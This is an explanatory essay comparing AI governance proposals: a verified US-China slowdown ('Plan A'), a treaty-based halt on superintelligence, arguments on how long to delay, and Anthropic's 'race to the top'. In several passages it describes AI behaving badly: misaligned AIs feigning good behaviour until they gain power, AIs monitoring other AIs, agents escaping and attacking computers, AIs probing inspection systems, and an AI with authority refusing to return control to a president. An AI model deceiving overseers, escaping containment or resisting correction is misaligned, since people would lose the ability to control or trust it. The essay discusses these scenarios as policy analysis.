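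During the pause in 2029, data centers may run existing models for customers but may not train new ones. Meanwhile, negotiators work out the conditions for resuming training.

When training resumes, both countries set the same limit on AI ability and raise it together. They let AI improve mainly through more compute and try to hold back better algorithms, because a government can shut down a data center but can't take back an algorithm that thousands of researchers already know. By the mid-2030s, AI matches the best human experts. Developers stop there and use it to work on alignment while people can still contain it.

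AI 2040 argues against holding AI at a lower level of ability for decades. Agreements between rivals often collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did, and hidden projects make progress in the meantime. Chips and algorithms also improve, so a dangerous model that now needs a giant data center might one day need only a university's computers, and inspectors could not find all the computer clusters of that size.

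### Research that everyone can see

The project proposes "total research transparency", under which companies would immediately publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. They would do their research in data centers that both governments monitor. Anyone, including a professor or a competitor, could rent compute there and experiment on the newest models. Separate data centers would serve customers, whose ordinary conversations could stay private.

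Open research would let outsiders check a company's assessment of whether its model is safe. Training an AI to be secretly loyal to its owner would also be harder, and a company would gain little from a dangerous new method because its competitors could copy it immediately.

The weights would remain secret, because anyone who stole them could remove a model's safeguards. The plan therefore limits the data leaving a research center to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a model whose weights filled 1,000 terabytes would take about 32 years to steal. A ten-terabyte model would take less than four months, so protecting smaller models would also depend on inspectors noticing the theft.

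Openness also helps those who cheat by running secret projects. The project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency, 47% if researchers work at secure sites and release edited reports, and 14% if they can't leave the sites. The project still recommends openness because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. But in the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's reply to a Google DeepMind policy researcher, a team member says the plan could work with less openness.

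In a discussion of the scenario with the AI Futures Project, one reader raised the more serious danger that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make counting chips useless. The reader wanted to criminalize spreading such knowledge. A member of the project replied that a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to one with enough political support. Another participant noted that if inspectors from both countries learned a secret algorithm, each government could use it without the other knowing. A third estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that remains true, controlling chips will also control most of the benefit of new algorithms.

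### Growth and the citizen's dividend

The economy would still grow very fast during the slowdown. In the scenario, it is growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and governments then cap growth at one doubling a year by rationing compute through tradable permits. The proceeds pay for a citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold, so most of the rise must come from something other than growth.

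Krier objects that the project moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to reliable robots that replace almost all workers. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz also finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. The chip controls probably would survive, but governments would have less money to compensate people who lost their jobs, and less to offer other countries for joining.

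Rapid growth could also start a new arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest-growing industries to special zones that all parties can inspect.

### Destroying computers to deter cheating

A deal that lets companies keep building data centers creates a hardware overhang, which anyone who breaks the deal could use to race. Plan A uses mutually assured compute destruction to deter this. China builds its new data centers in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's data centers are easy for the other to attack. The host countries get money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centers, and China destroys its chips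 rather than let them be captured. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles of China and the United States reversed. The chips also stop working unless the rival country keeps sending encrypted permission to continue. After a collapse, each side would have roughly the compute it had before the deal.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe deterrence by sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If a country tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and bombing data centers if those fail. They argue that the major powers can already do this, so the threat exists without any treaty. They also recommend building data centers far from cities so that an attack would be less likely to cause a wider war.

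A country that would otherwise lose the race has a strong motive to sabotage its rival, and it may keep its own data centers if it does. Under Plan A, a country that punishes a violation expects to lose its own data centers too. But without inspectors, a saboteur has to guess how close the rival is to superintelligence. It might miss a secret project, or mistake an ordinary training run for an attempt at world domination and bomb a nuclear-armed country. Plan A reduces that danger by letting each side see what the other is doing and settling beforehand how the new data centers could be destroyed.

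### Davidson's objection: a faster explosion if the deal fails

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study it. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, the explosion would therefore be faster than in 2030 by a factor of

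5² = 25 in 2033, and 5⁴ = 625 in 2040

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A cheater could also immediately use algorithms that researchers had published but regulators had banned. As more companies and countries acquired enough compute to start an explosion, each would have more reason to fear that someone else would go first.

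How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't do much more harm. But if the risk is only 10%, because a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, Plan A might cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

Davidson doubts that the threat to destroy compute would solve the problem. Somebody would have to detect the violation and destroy the data centers within days or even hours. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By then this would mean wrecking most of the physical economy. Davidson worries most that governments would refuse.

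Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could instead deter a country from punishing a cheater. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers only by accepting the loss of its own. Losing the data centers on both sides would also weaken China relative to the United States. In the scenario's 2040, China's compute would fall from a little over half of the American total to a tenth, because each country would have only the chips it keeps in protected storage.

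Suppose China counts this destruction as a loss of 30 points, and losing everything to a hostile AI or an American victory as a loss of 100. China should carry out the threat only if it thinks racing would bring more than a 30% chance of losing everything. A Chinese leader who puts the chance at 20% would rather race, and an American government that knows this may decide to cheat.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems strike automatically. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry. Davidson leans toward limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly. But algorithms leak more easily than chips, and the models they produce may reason in ways that people can't read.

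The project accepts that this could be a good alternative. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that limiting compute would answer Davidson's objection and be easier to enforce. One contributor to the scenario thinks heavy limits on compute alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Neither side is sure which version is safer, but starting with fewer chips seems better because it is easier to correct. Governments can allow more data centers if the limits prove too strict, but they would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy existing ones.

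### Secret projects

If inspectors trace 98.5% of chips, the remaining 1.5% could still supply a secret project. One branch of the scenario assumes that a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, which are powerful chips from 2022. At the start of 2029, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, and about half of them are used for AI research. The secret project therefore has about one two-hundredth as much compute as the world uses for AI research.

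The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A rough check gives a similar answer. In the model that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, a project with the same labor but one two-hundredth of the compute works at

0.005^0.45 ≈ 0.09

of the speed, so it needs about eleven years to make one year's progress. Leaked algorithms would help it go faster, which is why the plan relies mainly on compute for progress. The project still lists secret projects among the subjects that need more research.

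Cheating inside the declared data centers may be a greater danger, because those centers contain nearly all the compute. Davidson warns that a government could use millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the monitoring system, and suggests training AIs worldwide to refuse such work. Supporters of Plan A reply that several companies already develop powerful AI in secret, so even imperfect inspection would be an improvement.

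### Whether the two governments would agree

The project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even if they did, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. If the risk without the plan is 50%, adoption would lower it by 35 percentage points. Raising the chance of adoption by one percentage point would then cut the overall risk by 0.35 points, so the plan can be worth promoting even though governments probably won't adopt it.

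AI 2040 expects China to agree because it is behind and, as American AI improves, will prefer a guaranteed tie to a race it is losing. Some critics quoted by Mowshowitz think that China would never accept a deal that preserved American superiority, and that the United States would insist on one. Mowshowitz admits that an acceptable compromise would be hard to find, but thinks both sides could gain so much that they might manage it.

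Davidson worries that Plan A gives China too much. China would nearly catch up in compute and would get American algorithms for free. These terms might persuade Beijing to sign, but they also give Washington a reason to refuse. If the deal later collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centers, China might win the race, which Davidson fears could lead to a single global dictator.

American politics may be just as great an obstacle. The leading AI companies would probably fight a plan that forced them to publish their most valuable secrets. One reader of the project's announcement asked why a government that feared AI companies this much wouldn't nationalize them. Mowshowitz responds to such doubts by saying that politics can change very quickly in a crisis. In January 2020, few people would have predicted that governments would soon keep people at home and send them money. But those measures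 were temporary, while a deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036.

Other critics fear that the plan would give governments too much power. Krier objects to monitoring data centers and to letting officials decide which research to permit. The technology writer Ramez Naam calls the proposals a well-intentioned recipe for authoritarianism. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American president already has great power over AI companies through the Defense Production Act and export controls, and that monitoring would let the public and other countries see what the government can already see. This answers the objection only in part because, as one reader replied, a president who uses those powers today loses political support and risks defeat in court, so a permanent system of control would still make abuse easier.

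The two countries would also have to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each side would see the other's computers but has no procedures for making decisions. For example, it is not clear what would happen if China thought a new training method was safe and the United States did not. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact, as the American and Soviet governments were during the Second World War. That alliance shows that governments can cooperate closely without trusting each other. But the Americans and Soviets were fighting an enemy that nobody doubted was real, and they became rivals again soon after they won.

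People who don't expect superintelligence soon have little reason to accept any of these burdens. Buterin is unsure who is right. He suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Skeptics could accept this because they don't expect the signs to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since AI developers have already passed many supposed warning signs without stopping.

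### Handing over authority

AI 2040 proposes giving AIs the final say over the most dangerous decisions once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040. Elected leaders would still set ordinary policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. According to the proposal, this would protect the world from the human failures that threaten the deal, such as cheating and war.

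It is hard to know when to be confident that an AI is aligned, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation might behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Plan A therefore does not initially rely on the AIs' good intentions. They work in data centers they can't easily leave, AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and people constantly test the security. Researchers also deliberately create some misaligned AIs to study how they behave. Kokotajlo thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might solve alignment in a few years.

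Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that people and AIs working together will reach the wrong answers about alignment and then press ahead. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt AI development altogether. The project shares some of his concern, and considers the plan's most worrying failure to be a harmful AI design that passes every safeguard. But Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

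That reply conflicts with the project's reasons for moving quickly. A longer pause gives secret projects more time and the deal more chances to collapse, so officials would face growing pressure to approve the AIs they had. The handover would also be the hardest step to reverse, because an AI that can refuse to give a would-be dictator control of the missiles can also refuse a president with good reason to want it back. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised on the scenario, wants a slower handover, and Mowshowitz writes that the project would prefer one too.

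### The talks of 2026 and the control that Plan A requires

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Trump later rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The channel could still be useful if, for example, a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, because the American government could explain that it had not ordered the attack. But neither the dialogue nor the channel limits training or lets inspectors into data centers, so the two countries remain far from even the first step of Plan A.

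Earlier diplomacy suggests how long the remaining steps could take. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign their first agreement limiting long-range nuclear missiles until 1972. A similar nine-year gap starting in September 2026 would last until 2035, but in July Kokotajlo expected AI to take over AI research completely by about the end of 2028.

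Plan A would require much more control than a national law. Two rival governments would have to track nearly all the world's AI chips, limit what companies do with them and restrict economic growth for more than a decade. Some parts need much less control, since governments can track chips and companies can develop monitoring devices before any deal is reached. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the plan, thinks verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly.

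Plan A's most important assumption is that both governments will keep believing that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous than holding back. Inspectors can report a violation, but leaders have to decide whether to destroy much of their own economy in response. As in Grace's example of an arms race, they will hold back only while they think the risk of disaster is high enough. But if Plan A worked, people would live for years with very capable AIs and see no catastrophe. Many would conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, as some biologists did within three years of the pause on recombinant DNA.

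## Halting the development of superintelligence by treaty

Plan A lets AI improve until it matches the best human experts, so officials must repeatedly decide whether the next model is safe. A halt would replace most of these decisions with one rule: nobody trains a more capable general AI until there are strong reasons to think superintelligence would be safe. In the debate over AI 2040, this alternative is called Plan S. Most of its supporters want to build superintelligence eventually, but they are willing to wait decades.

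### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in." Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories came from varied backgrounds, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. In March 2023 the institute had asked for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley did not heed, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

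The statement is only a sentence long, which helps to explain its broad support. It leaves open who would enforce the prohibition and how anyone would know that a company was breaking it.

Some researchers had already concluded that nothing less than a halt would do. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four courses that governments might take. They could build an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to stop AI development everywhere, and then use it. The United States could race to build superintelligence in a national project. Governments could leave companies mostly alone, which Barnett and Scher call "light touch". Or rival countries could hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of each:

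| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), judge that every course except the halt carries an unacceptable risk. These ratings are their own judgments rather than the output of a model, and they depend on a prior belief that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rate the other courses less harshly. The comparison also came out a year before Plan A, so it doesn't show whether a halt is safer than a verified slowdown.

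### What the draft agreement bans

A draft treaty from 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most complete text is now Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI. Its fifteen articles define superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before training a model, so the draft limits something people can measure in advance, the number of operations used in training:

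| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation companies had already used to train some models. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. People could keep using all of these models. Many have public weights that nobody can recall, so the draft forbids using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

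A second limit covers hardware. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running efficiently, they take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster within the limit could train a small model but would need years to train a forbidden one.

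An executive council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues think the two countries could bring in nearly all the others. They would need to do so because a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a halt by both might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

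### Inspection and enforcement

Inspectors would start with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the hardest to hide. The plan is to monitor every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s by day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. A single H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a large data center needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Inspectors might also visit aluminum smelters, which use enough power to disguise a large data center. The smallest clusters could take two years to find, although the draft treaty gives countries only 120 days to declare and consolidate all their clusters.

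Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. If slow cables connect the chips, their owner can still serve customers with existing models but can't easily train a new one. Cameras, power measurements and repeated samples of the declared work would provide further checks.

The treaty is weakest when one of the two leading countries, the United States and China, suspects the other of cheating. Either can ask for a surprise inspection, but the council has to agree unanimously, so each country could block inspections of its own sites. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan because it took away this kind of veto. Scher and colleagues keep the veto and rely on each country's own spies and satellites to catch cheating, along with whistleblowers, to whom members would offer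 asylum.

The draft also allows each member to act alone. If a member has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. It must state publicly what would make it stop, and other members promise not to retaliate. Members may also act against countries outside the agreement, which have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a strike on a country that has them could start the kind of war that the agreement is partly meant to prevent.

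A member could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers can fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### When the halt would end

The agreement has no end date. In their commentary, which is separate from the treaty's terms, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also suggest that strong controls on misuse should be in place and that a single internationally monitored project should do the work. The council would have to agree to raise the limits, so either government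 could prolong the halt by refusing.

That makes a hasty decision to resume less likely, but it also makes the halt easier to prolong for bad reasons. A country that was behind when the halt began might refuse to resume until it had caught up in some other way. Critics also worry about authoritarian abuse, because the agreement requires governments to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, if anyone could control it at all.

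### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

A limit on operations holds back AI only as long as researchers don't find ways to do more with the same number. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests on a single scale so that they could compare models from different years, and estimated a faster rate, about sixfold a year. After three years at that rate, the same ability needs

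6 × 6 × 6 = 216

times less compute. A model that took 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began would then take about 4.6 × 10²¹, which is low enough that nobody would have to report it. The effect on what someone could do with 16 unmonitored H100s is just as large:

| Years after the limit takes effect | Time to match a 10²⁴ model, if algorithms improve threefold a year | Time if they improve sixfold a year |
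|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3.4 days |

The danger comes when the compute needed for superintelligence falls to the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Matching the capability of today's 10²⁴ models would not be a disaster, since people already use stronger ones. Suppose superintelligence would take 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, ten thousand times the limit. If that requirement fell threefold each year, it would reach the limit in a little over eight years. If it fell sixfold each year, it would take about five. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take with today's methods, which is one reason Scher and colleagues set the limit so low.

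The council could keep lowering the limits, but they would soon cover ordinary computers. To offset a 216-fold gain, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about a thirteenth of one, which is less powerful than a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor ordinary computers.

Improving hardware also makes a compute limit harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows by about 30% each year. A limit stated in H100s still allows the same amount of compute as chips improve, but more people can afford that amount and hide it in a smaller space.

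During a halt, algorithms would probably improve more slowly than the recent rate these calculations assume, because researchers test new algorithms on large numbers of chips, and a halt would take most of those chips away. If progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a 216-fold gain would take about thirteen years instead of three. A compute limit would therefore help slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it, but even the slower rate would be too fast for a halt of several decades.

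### Banning the research as well

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes algorithms more efficient. They call such bans "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the compute limits last. A single discovery might undermine those limits without the warning that a steady trend would give. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold. Someone might also find a very different approach that needs few chips.

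The ban would cover work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. It would also cover funding, teaching and publishing this work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. That boundary will be hard to draw, because a better way to train a model on chemistry may also work for any other model.

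Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so the draft treaty relies mainly on monitoring people. Governments would interview researchers who used to do the banned work, track where they are employed, and place auditors in organizations that do similar research. When someone applied to train a medium-sized model, inspectors would check the code for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

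How well monitoring researchers works depends on how many there are. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A large secret program would probably attract notice as people left their jobs and stopped publishing, but a few researchers with an unusual idea and ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

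Governments have tried to control the spread of nuclear weapons knowledge. In 1994 they set up a center to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work, so that the scientists would have less reason to sell their skills. American law also treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question for many more people.

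One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could do little to advance the creation of superintelligence, so it would be enough to stop training and let people run the models they had. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research work. If a halt began now, a company could obey every limit on training while its existing models searched for better algorithms. To detect this, inspectors would have to see what people were asking the models to do, which is much more intrusive than measuring electricity. Scher and colleagues had given this need for closer inspection as a reason to stop early.

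### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would end those deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of waiting would cost the average living person a 0.75% chance of being saved. Let *p* be the chance that building it now kills everyone, and *q* the chance after a year of further safety work. A living person survives with probability 1 − *p* if we go ahead, and 0.9925 × (1 − *q*) if we wait. Waiting is better when

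*p* − *q* > 0.0075 × (1 − *q*)

A year's delay has to reduce the risk by about 0.75 percentage points if the risk is small, or by about 0.6 points if it is near 20%. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, half that reduction would be enough.

A year's delay seems easy to justify on these terms, but a halt of several decades does not. If the halt eventually removes the risk completely, then at the present death rate the average living person benefits from a delay of up to 14 years when the risk is 10%, and up to about 30 years when it is 20%. The real figures are somewhat lower, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Anyone who wants a thirty-year halt on that basis must be counting something besides the survival of people alive today.

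Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the case for haste on behalf of the living. Opponents often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years more. Building superintelligence immediately then increases life expectancy as long as

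(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it leaves out waiting until it is safer. When Bostrom includes that option, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and it is longer only if the risk is very high and falls slowly. Going ahead early looks better if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished. Bostrom makes short delays look worse than they are by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves people 40 years to live on average. That rate is more than three times the present one.

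Few people would bet their lives this way. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Allowing for this caution lengthens the best delay somewhat. People's interests also differ, since someone with a 10% chance of dying this year loses far more from a year's delay than a healthy teenager does. But a medical advance that came without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful for everyone. Bostrom calculates that if aging slowed by 90%, a 50-year wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years does now. If the draft agreement's exceptions for medical AI led to such an advance, they would strengthen the case for a long halt as well as make the halt less harmful.

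The largest omission is people who have not been born. Bostrom counted them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and reached a very different conclusion. If civilization could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up only 1% of that time, so it would be worth accepting to make survival one percentage point more likely. To the average person alive today, the same gain is worth a delay of about sixteen months.

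*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves this perspective for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the discussion of the paper that he does not consider the interests of existing people the whole of ethics, but thinks they may be part of it and are worth analyzing separately.

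Counting future generations makes a long halt much easier to justify. But other dangers, such as nuclear war, continue during a halt, so it has to reduce the risk from AI by more than the risk they add in that time. The halt also has to end, because a civilization that never built superintelligence might lose most of what future people could have gained.

### Whether to halt or to slow down

Supporters of a halt and supporters of Plan A agree that either would be better than the present race. They disagree mainly about how long an agreement would last and how useful more capable AI would be for alignment.

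One of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 35% to 40% chance that an international deal would collapse or become badly impaired within five years. If that risk stayed constant, it would be about 9% a year, and a deal would have only about a 15% chance of avoiding both for twenty years. Astral Codex Ten points to the agreements limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades. Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer, though it requires much less of the strongest countries than a halt would.

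If an agreement is likely to fail soon, what people achieve before then matters a great deal. If it collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent much of that time working with better AI than anyone has today, and they might have made real progress on alignment. Under a halt, they would have had the same three years but weaker tools. Bostrom's paper gives another reason to want better tools. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a human-level system but before they release it, because researchers can then test the actual system. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing there, perhaps for months or a few years.

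Scher and colleagues would stop well before that point. They doubt that the first AIs able to do alignment research would be good enough to solve the hard problems, and AIs that were good enough would be more dangerous. Researchers would also have to trust the work of systems whose honesty they were still trying to establish. One critic of Plan A adds that the things AI is becoming good at are not what holds alignment research back.

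An invented example shows how these disagreements combine. Suppose alignment needs another twenty years of work with today's AI. Better AI would cut this to five years, but each year of using it carries a 3% chance of catastrophe. The chance of finishing before the deal fails or a catastrophe happens is then:

| Chance that the deal fails each year | Halt | Slowdown with better AI |
|---|---|---|
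| 9% | 15% | 54% |
| 1% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 84% |

The slowdown is far better than the halt if the deal is fragile, and slightly worse if the deal is very durable. The result also depends on how useful the AI is. If it made the research only 1.5 times as fast, the work would take over thirteen years, and with a 1% yearly chance of failure the slowdown would succeed in only 58% of cases, against 82% for the halt. The table assumes that the two kinds of deal are equally durable. The same Plan A author guesses that a halt would be more fragile, because better AI could supply technologies that help hold a deal together, but is not confident of this.

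Some supporters of a halt would use the time to make people more intelligent instead. Bostrom reports that Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition. This is a version of Vinge's hope that people would amplify their own intelligence first. The children would need at least twenty years to grow up, so the plan makes sense only if the treaty is very durable.

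Even Plan A acknowledges that a halt has the advantage of a simple rule. Under Plan A, regulators in many countries would have to judge each new model while companies pressed them to approve it, and one bad judgment could be fatal. Under a halt, the answer would stay no until there was a strong consensus to change it. The difficult judgments would still come when the halt ended, but governments would have had years to prepare for them.

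Governments could also make a halt harder to break by dismantling the factories that make AI chips and scrapping existing chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough to race, which would give others ample time to respond. They decided against this measure because people would also lose existing AI. Their draft instead lets the council limit how many chips the world makes each year. The limit partly avoids the problem Davidson sees in Plan A, where a growing stock of chips would make any collapse more dangerous.

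The two plans are most alike at the start, when both require governments to find the chips, watch the data centers and stop training for a time. Work on any of these would serve either plan. Plan A would resume training within about a year. The preferred version of Plan S would wait at least three to five years, and MIRI's might wait for decades. Some critics think a pause must last at least several years to break the companies' momentum, so that people come to treat training a new model as something rare and dangerous. After a pause as short as Plan A's, the companies would still have their staff, chips and plans for the next model.

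## Choosing an option when its effects may be the reverse of those intended

Any attempt to steer the transition may make it worse. A pause can leave a surplus of chips that speeds up the next burst of progress, and because of technology coupling, alignment research can help people build more capable AI. Vinge warned in 1993 that it might not be clear which nudge is right. People who want to improve the odds still have to choose, and the founding of Anthropic shows that they may not know even years later whether they chose well.

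### Founding AI companies to make AI safer

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly so that Google would not be the only company to control the most powerful AI. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, hoping to build AI more carefully. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei explains the theory behind the company, which he calls the "race to the top". It rests on five claims:

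- The danger from AI is not a fixed roll of the dice, because it depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.
- Many organizations can build powerful AI, so how they build it matters enormously.
- A careful company can invent better safety methods and show that responsible practices are possible.
- Its competitors will then copy these methods and practices.
- The company removes more risk this way than it adds by speeding up the field.

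Few people dispute that developers' choices matter, but the number of developers helps Amodei's case less than it seems to. When only a handful of companies are at the frontier, a new one can influence its rivals' safety practices, but it also pushes them to move faster by giving them another serious competitor. If there were dozens, one more would have little effect on either safety practices or the pace.

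Amodei's evidence that competitors copy good practices comes mainly from hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, objects that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them, since the companies faced the same pressure from regulators.

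The claim about overall risk is the hardest to establish. Amodei admits that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Anthropic held back once, when it decided not to release an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that a race began anyway and that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars.

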